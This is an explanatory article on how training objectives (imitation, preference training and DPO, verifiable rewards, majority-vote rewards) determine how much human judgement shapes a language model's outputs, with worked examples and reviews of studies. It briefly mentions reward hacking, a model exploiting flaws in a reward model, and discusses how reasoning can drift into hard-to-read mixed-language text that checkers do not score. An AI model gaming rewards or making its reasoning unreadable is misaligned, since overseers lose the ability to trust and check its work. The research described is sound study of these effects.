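# How the training objective determines how much human feedback shapes an AI system's outputs

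## Where human judgement enters training

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Its developers then adjust it with a training signal, a quantity that determines which outputs training makes more or less likely. The signal may come from solutions people wrote, people's choices between outputs, a program that checks answers, or the model's own outputs. Human judgement influences the finished system differently depending on the source. Developers also make judgements outside the signal, for instance when they choose the tasks.

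### The basic terms

Suppose a developer wants a model to solve this school mathematics problem and show its working: "A shop sells pencils in packs of 12. Maya buys 5 packs and gives 17 pencils away. How many does she have left?" The correct answer is 43.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect the two fields by treating the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Suppose that for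 the pencil problem the policy puts 45% of its probability on solutions that end in 53 (a common subtraction slip), 30% on solutions that end in 43, and the rest on solutions that end in various other numbers.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It might continue the pencil problem with a solution or with a second problem, because worksheets contain both.

A reward is a number assigned to an output, such as 1 for a solution that meets the standard and 0 for one that does not. The training procedure samples several solutions from the model and scores them. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers, often billions, that determine its probabilities) would make the high-scoring solutions more likely. A gradient update shifts each parameter a small step in the direction that does. One update changes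 little, so training repeats the process many times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that went through 10,400 training steps, each on 32 questions with 16 sampled outputs per question.

### One problem, four signals

In imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, a person writes out a solution, such as "five packs of 12 make 60, and 60 minus 17 is 43". Each update raises the probability of that text, token by token. The writer chooses every word, so their judgement covers the working as well as the answer. They make that judgement once per example, before training starts, though training may reuse the example many times. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made 16 passes over demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Nobody judges the text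 the model generates itself, so if its attempts contain a slip that no demonstrator ever made, nobody marks it as wrong. Liu and colleagues add that demonstrations are expensive, and that for qualities such as tone or creativity there is often no single correct response.

Preference training requires less work from the person, who reads two solutions and picks one. For example, one solution might give 43 with no working, while the other shows every step and arrives at 53. The record shows which solution the labeler picked, but not which line decided it. Developers then usually train a reward model on many such choices to predict how much people would like an output, and use it to score solutions that nobody has read. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Labelers working for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt,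 which yields 6 to 36 pairs, across 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on video games and simulated robot tasks, collecting human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

With a verifiable reward, a program scores the model's responses. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems. The program extracts the final number from each response, compares it with a stored answer, and awards 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Human judgement enters through the stored answer, which someone settled when the problem was added to the collection. The program reuses that answer each time the problem recurs,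 about 13 times in the trial runs. It does not check the working, so a solution that reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out still earns 10, and one that is correct until a slip at the end earns 0.

The last signal needs no stored answer. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Solutions that end in that answer receive 1 and all others 0; then the model updates and the loop repeats. No person judges any part of a solution. For the pencil problem, about 29 of the 64 solutions would end in 53 and about 19 in 43, so the update would strengthen the slip that produces 53. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains a larger share of the vote from round to round. According to *Detecting and Mitigating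 the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Even so, Zuo and colleagues recorded large gains. One model's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school competition.

### Human influence as a counterfactual

The human influence on a model is how much its outputs would change if the human judgements used in its training had been different. Training on the original judgements and on an altered set, with the same procedure, produces two policies. Each policy assigns probabilities to solutions of the pencil problem, and the influence is the distance between the two distributions. A common measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

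The effect of a change in human judgement depends on what changes and on the training objective. Suppose people preferred diagrams to written arithmetic. Under imitation training, they would have written solutions with diagrams, and the model would produce diagrams. Under preference training, the reward model would score diagrams higher, and the policy would shift towards them, provided it sometimes drew one. If training checks only the final number, this preference has no effect, and only a different stored answer would change the outcome. If a majority vote among the model's own answers replaces the stored answer, people can't change the outcome that way either.

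Measuring the full effect of human feedback means training the model twice. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a local approximation that takes less computation. An influence function gives the rate at which a model's parameters would change if the weight of one training example changed by a tiny amount, and from that the effect on the model's error over a chosen set of test comparisons. To test the method, they flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 human comparisons so that the flipped labels favoured longer responses. Influence scores identified these labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection methods did. In the original, unflipped data, human annotators checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged and found 47 of them mislabelled. The technique covers only small changes to single judgements,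 and it measures their effect on the reward model, which is one step before the outputs that users see.

Influence in this sense is different from the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of a person's time comparing its movements. If the person had made the opposite choices, the robot would presumably have learned some other movement, so a modest number of comparisons had a great deal of influence. Thousands of labels may have very little influence if they only endorse what a model already does.

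Human influence on a model's outputs also does not guarantee that people will approve of them. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. If they were right, human judgement strongly shaped the outputs in a direction that nobody wanted. Conversely, people may approve of outputs that human judgement did not shape. A teacher may admire the steps in a model's solution even though its training checked only the final number.

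R1-Zero shows why resemblance to human text is harder to separate from human influence. DeepSeek trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, giving equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Yet in the middle of an algebra problem the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where the model reconsiders what it has already written.

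No labeler asked for such phrases, and neither reward was based on them. They most likely came from the base model's training text, in which people thinking through a problem write in much the same way. Reinforcement learning then made the phrases more frequent because they tended to accompany correct answers. Nobody judged the quality of R1-Zero's reasoning, so under the counterfactual definition such judgements had no influence on it. The answer key had some influence, and a base model trained on different human writing would very probably have reasoned in a different style. Training kept R1-Zero only loosely tied to its base model. A small KL penalty kept it near a reference policy, which is normally a fixed earlier version of the model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed English with Chinese and was often hard to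 read.

### Less visible entry points

A count of labels misses the human judgement in pretraining text and in the choice of tasks. Lambert and colleagues limited their verifiable rewards to mathematics and to instructions whose constraints a program can test, because these are easy to check. Such a choice can also affect performance on very different tasks. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics scored below ordinary instruction-trained models on a benchmark of real user requests. Even the majority-vote method depends on people to choose the problems, since Zuo and colleagues drew theirs from existing benchmarks. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list first seeded with its own employees.

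Small choices in the checker's design add up. A program that reads the last number in a response would reject a correct solution to a pencil problem if it ended with "she has 43 left after giving away 17". Training with that program would teach the model to end on the answer, even though nobody expressed a preference about that point of style. For harder mathematics, Lambert and colleagues wrote a more forgiving check that looks for the answer in three ways. They also deducted 10 points from any response that reached the length limit before it finished.

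Written principles can shape a very large number of labels. The OpenAI researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they count themselves among the people whose preferences their model follows. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under predefined guidelines. For helpfulness, an earlier DeepSeek model compared responses in place of a person, judging each pair four times, and DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs in training. Human judgement influenced those comparisons mainly through the prompt that told the model how to compare responses and through the judging model's own training.

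People also decide when to stop training. Lambert and colleagues tested their smaller model every 100 steps and kept the version with the best overall results on two benchmarks, which came before the end of the run. In imitation training at OpenAI, the error on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but the researchers continued to 16 passes because human ratings were still improving. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. It found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

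### History of the training pipeline

Imitation requires someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, started from tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against it. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from human preferences, but on much simpler problems.

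In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train a language model to follow general instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The model learned first from the demonstrations and then from a reward model trained on the rankings. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

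Lambert and colleagues introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. They kept the existing training procedure but replaced the reward model with a verification function. They acknowledged that others had already trained models with rewards based on answer matching and code execution. R1-Zero, released in January 2025, was trained without demonstrations, and in April 2025 Zuo and colleagues trained a model without an answer key.

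Developers have mostly added newer training signals to the older ones instead of replacing them. *Tülu 3* is trained on demonstrations, then preferences, then verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages: imitation of a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, a second, larger round of imitation, and a final stage that combined rules with reward models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, explains that preference rewards come later because reasoning skills are fragile and must be solid first. R1's helpfulness reward applied only to the final summary, while its safety reward also covered the reasoning. In 2026 Liu and colleagues still describe demonstrations, a reward model and policy optimisation as the standard pipeline, and treat verifiable rewards and feedback from AI models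 as extensions of it. It is less certain how closely the leading commercial systems follow these recipes; Lambert and colleagues observed in 2024 that most successful models came with little information about their training.

Some recent work combines the signals in a single stage. Bhaskar and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning before it responds, as in training with verifiable rewards, but score the response with a reward model trained on human preferences. Models trained this way scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models given preference training without written reasoning. The reward model scores only the response, so human preferences shape the reasoning indirectly, through its effect on the response.

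## What the mathematics of each objective predicts

Every training signal defines an objective, a quantity to maximize. For imitation, preference training and verifiable rewards, a short calculation gives the policy that perfect training would produce. These ideal policies differ most in how they treat the wording of an output.

Suppose a model has only three possible outputs for the pencil problem. The reference policy, which is the model before further training, writes a correct solution in plain English with probability 0.30, a correct solution that keeps switching between English and Chinese with probability 0.02, and a wrong solution in plain English with probability 0.68.

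### Imitation training

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the objective contains a term for every token that a demonstrator wrote:

log p(response) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + …

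For each token in the demonstration, the update raises that token's score in proportion to how far its probability is below 1. It lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to that alternative's probability. If the policy gives a Chinese word a 10% probability where the demonstrator wrote "minus", the update lowers that word's score, whether or not using it would have led to the right final answer.

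To find where this process ends, let d(y) be the share of demonstrators who would write response y, and p(y) the policy's probability for it. With unlimited demonstrations, the average log-probability equals a constant minus the KL divergence

KL(d ‖ p) = sum over all y of d(y) × log( d(y) / p(y) ).

This is never negative and is zero only when p equals d, so the best policy is d itself. If 97% of demonstrators would write the plain correct solution and 3% would make the slip, the best policy produces those outputs at the same rates and never mixes languages. The result does not depend on the reference probabilities, so it does not matter how common the mixed solution was at the start.

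A model trained by imitation reproduces faults as often as they appear in its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers may want a model to know about it, but they don't want the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

The calculation also doesn't cover prompts unlike those the demonstrators answered. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions to a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, with every face card worth 10. They tested the models on a variant in which jacks, queens and kings count as 11, 12 and 13. One model's success rate on the variant peaked at 17.5% early in training and fell to 9.0% by the end, while its accuracy under the original rules kept rising. This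 is preliminary work on a single game, but it shows that fitting a finite set of examples more closely can make a model worse at problems unlike those examples.

### Preference training

People do not always make the same choice between two outputs, so preference training needs a model of how choices depend on quality. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each output a reward r and assumes that the probability of choosing output a over output b is

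P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [ exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) ],

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Let the plain correct solution have a reward of 1, the mixed correct solution 0.2 and the wrong solution 0. People would then choose the plain correct solution over the mixed one 69% of the time, and the mixed one over the wrong one 55% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards affect the choices, as Liu and colleagues point out, so rewards of 11, 10.2 and 10 would fit the same data equally well.

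The policy then trains to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

This KL divergence is the average of log( p(y) / ref(y) ) over the policy's outputs, where ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of y. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs near those on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety.

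The optimum has a simple form. Define a new distribution

opt(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) over every possible output, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log( opt(y) / ref(y) ) + β × log Z.

Substituting this expression for the reward into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

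objective = β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ opt).

The policy does not affect the first term. The second term reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy equals opt, so opt is the unique optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives this proof and adds that multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimum unchanged. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. For example, the *Tülu 3* checker awards 10 for a correct answer, which gives the same optimum as awarding 1 and using a β one tenth the size.

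With β at 0.25, the formula multiplies the probability of the plain correct solution by exp(4), or about 54.6, and that of the mixed solution by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. The wrong solution keeps a multiplier of 1. After division by Z, the plain solution has a probability of 95.8%, the mixed solution 0.3% and the wrong solution 4.0%. The odds of plain over mixed among the correct solutions rise from 15:1 to about 368:1.

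That is a 24.5-fold increase, although people favoured the plain solution by odds of only 2.2 to 1. The optimum raises the human odds to the power 1/β, which is 4 here, and 2.2255 to the fourth power is 24.5. This exponent turns a moderate human preference into a near-total one in the policy, and it amplifies errors in the reward model in the same way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. The formula is hard to use directly because Z sums over every possible output, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the β × log Z term, which is the same for both outputs, cancels. The probability of each human choice then depends only on the policy and the reference, and the policy can be trained directly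 on the comparisons by maximum likelihood.

For the two correct solutions, DPO fits the 69% preference exactly when the odds of plain over mixed have risen by a factor of exp(0.8/0.25), which is again 24.5. Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

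The derivation of this equivalence requires that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes and that the policy can represent the optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) attributes failures of DPO to an implicit assumption behind the method. If a finite set of comparisons contains no mixed-language solutions, it also constrains them only indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes the practical drawback that DPO learns only from preference data, whereas other policy-training methods accept any reward, including one from a program.

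### Verifiable rewards

A checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise fits into the same formula. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) treats the reasoning and the solution together as one output and gives it a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer. The optimum multiplies the reference probability of every correct output by exp(1/β) and that of every wrong output by 1, then divides by Z. For any two correct outputs a and b,

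opt(a) / opt(b) = [ ref(a) × exp(1/β) ] / [ ref(b) × exp(1/β) ] = ref(a) / ref(b).

The multiplier cancels, so the odds between equally rewarded outputs are the same as under the reference policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every wrong output.

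| Output | Reference | Human-preference reward | Preference optimum | Checker's reward | Checker's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, right | 30% | 1 | 95.8% | 1 | 90.2% |
| Mixed languages, right | 2% | 0.2 | 0.3% | 1 | 6.0% |
| Plain English, wrong | 68% | 0 | 4.0% | 0 | 3.7% |
| Odds of plain over mixed, among right outputs | 15:1 | | about 368:1 | | 15:1 |

The last two policies can be compared using the counterfactual definition of human influence. If people had liked the mixed solution as much as the plain one, its reward would have been 1, and preference training would have ended at the checker's optimum. The influence of that one judgement under preference training is the KL divergence between these two policies, about 0.05. This is small next to the total divergence from the reference policy, about 0.99, because the mixed solution was rare to begin with. Under the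 checker, the same change of taste has zero influence.

The mixed solution still triples its share under the checker, from 2% to 6%. In this example every mixed-language solution is right, while only 31% of the plain English ones are. More generally, suppose a chain of thought leads to a right answer with probability q under the reference policy. Adding up the outputs that begin with that chain gives

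opt(chain) = ref(chain) × [ 1 − q + q × exp(1/β) ] / Z.

At β = 0.25, the bracketed term is about 1 + 53.6q, so a chain gains more when it is more likely to lead to a right answer. The expression does not depend on whether a person can read the chain.

The harder the problem, the more the probability of a correct output can grow. If the reference policy is right with probability A, then Z equals 1 − A + A × exp(1/β), and the probability of a correct output can grow by at most a factor of 1/A. That limit is about 3.1 in the example and 1,000 on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts. Whatever style the rare successful attempts happen to have can then become the usual style for that problem.

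Dymetman uses the same quantities to derive the share of correct outputs at the optimum, which is A × exp(1/β) / Z. To reach 90%, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Z is easier to handle here than in preference training because A can be estimated from samples, but *Beyond Normalization* (2026) still describes Z as intractable because it sums over all outputs.

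*SAGE* (2026) treats the link to the reference probabilities as a weakness, because rare ways of reasoning grow only in proportion to how common they already were. This makes it hard for a model to discover an unusual method, but it also safeguards readability, because an unusual notation is hard to discover for the same reason.

### Removing the penalty

Some developers set β to zero. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) does so for rule-based rewards, following other recent work. The objective is then just the average reward, and every policy that always answers correctly scores 1.

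With β at 0.25, a policy that wrote only the plain correct solution would score 0.70 after the penalty, and one that wrote only the mixed solution would score 0.02. With β at zero, these two policies and every blend of them tie. Dymetman stresses that this differs from making β very small. Under a tiny penalty, correct policies still rank by their closeness to the reference, and the best is the filtered model, which writes the plain solution 93.75% of the time and the mixed one 6.25%. Without a penalty, the objective favors no correct policy over another, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

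Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that path for a simple model in which every output has its own adjustable score. An output's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under continuous training,

rate of change of log( p(a) / p(b) ) = p(a) × advantage(a) − p(b) × advantage(b).

Both correct solutions start with an advantage of 0.68. The plain one has a higher probability, so the right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.68 − 0.02 × 0.68, or about 0.19, and the odds in its favour grow. Solving the equation gives odds of about 104:1 when accuracy reaches the 96% of the checker's optimum, and about 200:1 at 99%. If the starting probabilities had been swapped, the mixed solution would have been favoured by the same odds. Exact ties are unstable because random initialisation or sampling noise soon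 makes one output more likely than the other.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the prediction on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, where a standard training method put most of its probability on one region. They call such a collapse inevitable. That is true of their model, but it depends on each output's update being multiplied by that output's current probability. A training rule that raised each log-probability in proportion to the advantage alone would keep the odds at 15:1.

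The outputs of a real language model do not have separate scores. They share parameters, so an update that favours one also changes the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what happens to the odds between two groups of outputs that a checker accepts. Their groups are correct answers and errors that the checker misses, but the calculation requires only that both receive a reward of 1, so it holds for readable and unreadable solutions too. Let s be the direction in which the parameters must move to raise a group's log-probability fastest, and let q now be the mixed solutions' share of accepted outputs. The odds of mixed over plain rise when

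(s_mixed − s_plain) · (s_plain − s_wrong) + q × ‖s_mixed − s_plain‖² > 0.

If every output has its own score, the left side equals −1 + 2q, so the mixed solution gains only when it already makes up more than half of the accepted outputs. This agrees with the equation from Sinha and colleagues. When outputs share parameters, the product on the left can be positive, and then even a rare style can gain. The product is positive if the change that favours plain correct solutions over wrong ones also favours mixed solutions over plain ones. This might happen if the parameters that make a solution more thorough also make a switch of language more likely. No general theorem gives the sign of the product in a large model.

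### Routes to unreadable text

Under these formulas, unreadable text can spread for several reasons, the most direct being that it succeeds more often. This effect is modest in the table because the policy can also learn to finish its plain English solutions correctly. If training could change only how often the model uses each style, and not how accurate each style is, the optimum would make each style's probability proportional to its original probability times exp(success rate / β). With success rates of 100% for mixed and 31% for plain, the mixed style would rise from 2% of outputs to about 25% at β = 0.25 and about 95% at β = 0.1.

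*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) finds a similar result for a penalty on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. The highest-reward strategy is guaranteed at least 1 − ε of the probability once its reward lead divided by β reaches (1 − its reference probability) / ε. Under this penalty, a β of about 0.035 or less would be enough for the mixed style to take 95% of the outputs. Changing the direction of the penalty therefore does not protect a less successful style when β is small.

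A length penalty can have the same effect even when two styles are equally accurate. If the mixed-language solution is shorter and the penalty gives it an advantage of 0.2 over the plain one, the odds of plain over mixed fall from 15:1 to about 6.7:1 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.05 they reverse, and the mixed solution becomes 3.6 times as common as the plain one. Training can therefore favor mixed languages even if its designers only wanted shorter responses.

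Drift can also occur because nothing holds the policy in place, either because the penalty is left out or because the reference policy is replaced during training. If each round of training reached its optimum and the result became the new reference, the multipliers would accumulate, and k rounds would produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k. A pure checker would still not change the odds between correct outputs. With the length advantage of 0.2, however, the odds would fall to about 6.7:1, 3:1 and 1.4:1 over three rounds, and the mixed solution would be more likely after the fourth. DeepSeek did replace R1-Zero's reference repeatedly, but the formulas are not enough to determine which of these mechanisms caused the model to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning.

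### How much information people supply

The objectives also differ in how much information people can convey through them. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It conveys less when people choose inconsistently. If people choose the plain solution 69% of the time, and nobody knows beforehand which of the two solutions they favor, a single comparison provides about 0.11 bits of information about which one they favor.

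A ranking of nine responses supplies at most 18.5 bits of information, although it produces 36 pairs, because the order of many pairs follows from the order of others. If all 33,000 prompts in the OpenAI comparison data had come with a nine-way ranking, the rankings would have contained at most 610,000 bits, or about 76 kilobytes.

A written demonstration supplies many bits, because every token the model could not predict with certainty adds information. If the model gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of one half, the solution supplies 200 bits. At 200 bits each, OpenAI's demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts would hold about 2.6 million bits. Much of that information would concern phrasing that no one cared about, so the bit count is an upper limit on what people communicated and a poor measure of how much of it mattered.

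An automatic check adds no human judgement beyond the stored answer. If every whole number from 0 to 99 was equally likely beforehand, the answer 43 provides about 6.6 bits of information, however often the program reuses it. A reward model's scores also add no new human judgement, since they reuse comparisons that people have already made. But those comparisons may have involved readability, and the reward model can apply what it learned from them to new outputs.

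Moya and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. They show that the complete record of training (prompts, responses, checker results and parameters) looks the same under different assumptions about which accepted outputs are actually correct, so more checks from the same program can't determine which assumption is right. The same reasoning applies to any quality the checker does not score. A person could mark the unreadable solutions in the log, but those marks would be a new human judgement and would have no effect unless training used them.

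### Limits of the argument

Training rarely reaches the optimum, partly because a model may be unable to represent it. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A checker accepts the 9 of the 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match. His policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot link the last token to the first except by repeating the same token throughout. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model would have put about 49% on the six accepted sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

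Other policies of the same limited kind came much closer to the filtered model, but the penalised objective did not favour them. A more capable policy, able to represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed when β was small and training started from the base model. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably. Dymetman presents the extension from this toy example to large models as a qualitative prediction of concentration, which does not specify which outputs will survive. The surviving style is likely to be one the model can easily produce reliably, which may or may not be easy for people to read.

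The formulas also average over all possible outputs, while training uses a limited sample. In a group of 16 samples, as in R1-Zero's training, an output with a 2% probability doesn't appear 72% of the time. Its score then changes only through the parameters it shares with the outputs that did appear. When it appears and is correct, training raises its score directly. A rare style can therefore disappear or become common partly by chance, especially without a penalty to pull the odds back.

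Finally, human text shapes the reference policy, through pretraining and usually through demonstrations. When no model trained on demonstrations was available, Rafailov and colleagues trained a reference policy to imitate the responses people had preferred. The 15:1 odds that the checker leaves unchanged reflect how seldom people switch languages mid-calculation. Different human writing would have given different odds, and the checker would have left those unchanged too.

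## Experiments that change the objective and keep the model fixed

Published chat models usually differ in pretraining text, size and every stage of training, so comparing two of them reveals little about any one training signal. Researchers can isolate a signal's effect by starting several training runs from the same model and changing only the objective. They can also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and measure what each stage changed.

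### When a model acquires its stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used both designs to find out when a language model acquires positions on contested questions. They started from four base models: Meta's Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. From a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, they kept 550 questions that call for a judgement rather than a fact, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

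At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, stayed neutral or opposed it. The model's stance distribution on a topic is the average of these estimates across its answers on that topic. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the stance's probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

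Imitation training shifted stances early and often by a large amount. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3 on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability neared its peak after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, as expected from an imitation objective. Among the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat are neutral and 67% in Alpaca are supportive.

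People wrote almost none of the answers in either dataset. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca's from an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers examined 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5's tendencies. If they are right, judgements that people made while training GPT-3.5 probably shaped Llama-3's answers on immigration, although WildChat's creators were not trying to teach any position on the subject.

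The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular datasets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains against a reward model with a KL penalty, and with SimPO, which learns from the pairs as DPO does but has no reference policy. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and trains the model until the chosen response leads by a set margin.

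Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift", but their results support a weaker claim. For UltraFeedback, they list changes on three topics (abortion, immigration and climate action) under each of three methods. In eight of these nine cases, at least one stance moved by 0.10 or more. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. The SimPO change is about 70% as large as the 0.38 shift they cite as evidence of how strongly imitation sets a model's values.

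Most of the new support for climate action replaced neutral answers. Many of the neutral answers in WildChat were refusals, so a general preference for helpful responses could have caused this shift even if no judge favoured climate action. The listed results are not enough to test this.

The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the lack of a "value gap" in these datasets, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses usually take similar stances and differ in tone, length or style. In preference training, a model learns from the differences within a pair, so it learns little about stances from such data. Preference training can still change other qualities a great deal. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied their method to a fine-tuned Llama model, its average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 11.5 to 35.4.

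### The same pairs with opposite labels

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a deliberate value gap. A larger Qwen model wrote a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the data marked every supportive response as chosen, and the other reversed the labels. The versions differ only in their labels, so comparing models trained on each comes close to measuring human influence directly, although the researchers assigned the labels by rule instead of collecting them from people.

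The table gives the difference between the two runs in the probability of a supportive answer. Each figure is the drift under one set of labels minus the drift under the other, which is a valid comparison because both runs start from the same fine-tuned model.

| Topic | WildChat, then PPO | WildChat, then DPO | WildChat, then SimPO | Alpaca, then PPO | Alpaca, then DPO | Alpaca, then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
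| Abortion | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Climate action | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Immigration | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The WildChat results are for the smaller Llama-3. The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3 and Qwen-3 after Alpaca, which is probably a copying error, so the Alpaca results may be for either model.

Reversing the labels had almost no effect in some cases and a very large effect in others. Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the stances learned by imitation, and they attribute this to its KL penalty. Their claim fits the WildChat results but not the Alpaca results, where PPO's differences are between 0.42 and 0.50. One possible reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model itself produces. If the model nearly always stays neutral, the reward model has few supportive or opposing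 answers to score, so a preference between them has little effect on training.

They also say that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours and only partly instils one it does not. On immigration, DPO raised opposition by 0.46 when the labels favoured opposition. On abortion, however, where the model's answers were mostly neutral before training, it raised opposition by 0.90 with one set of labels and support by 0.84 with the other.

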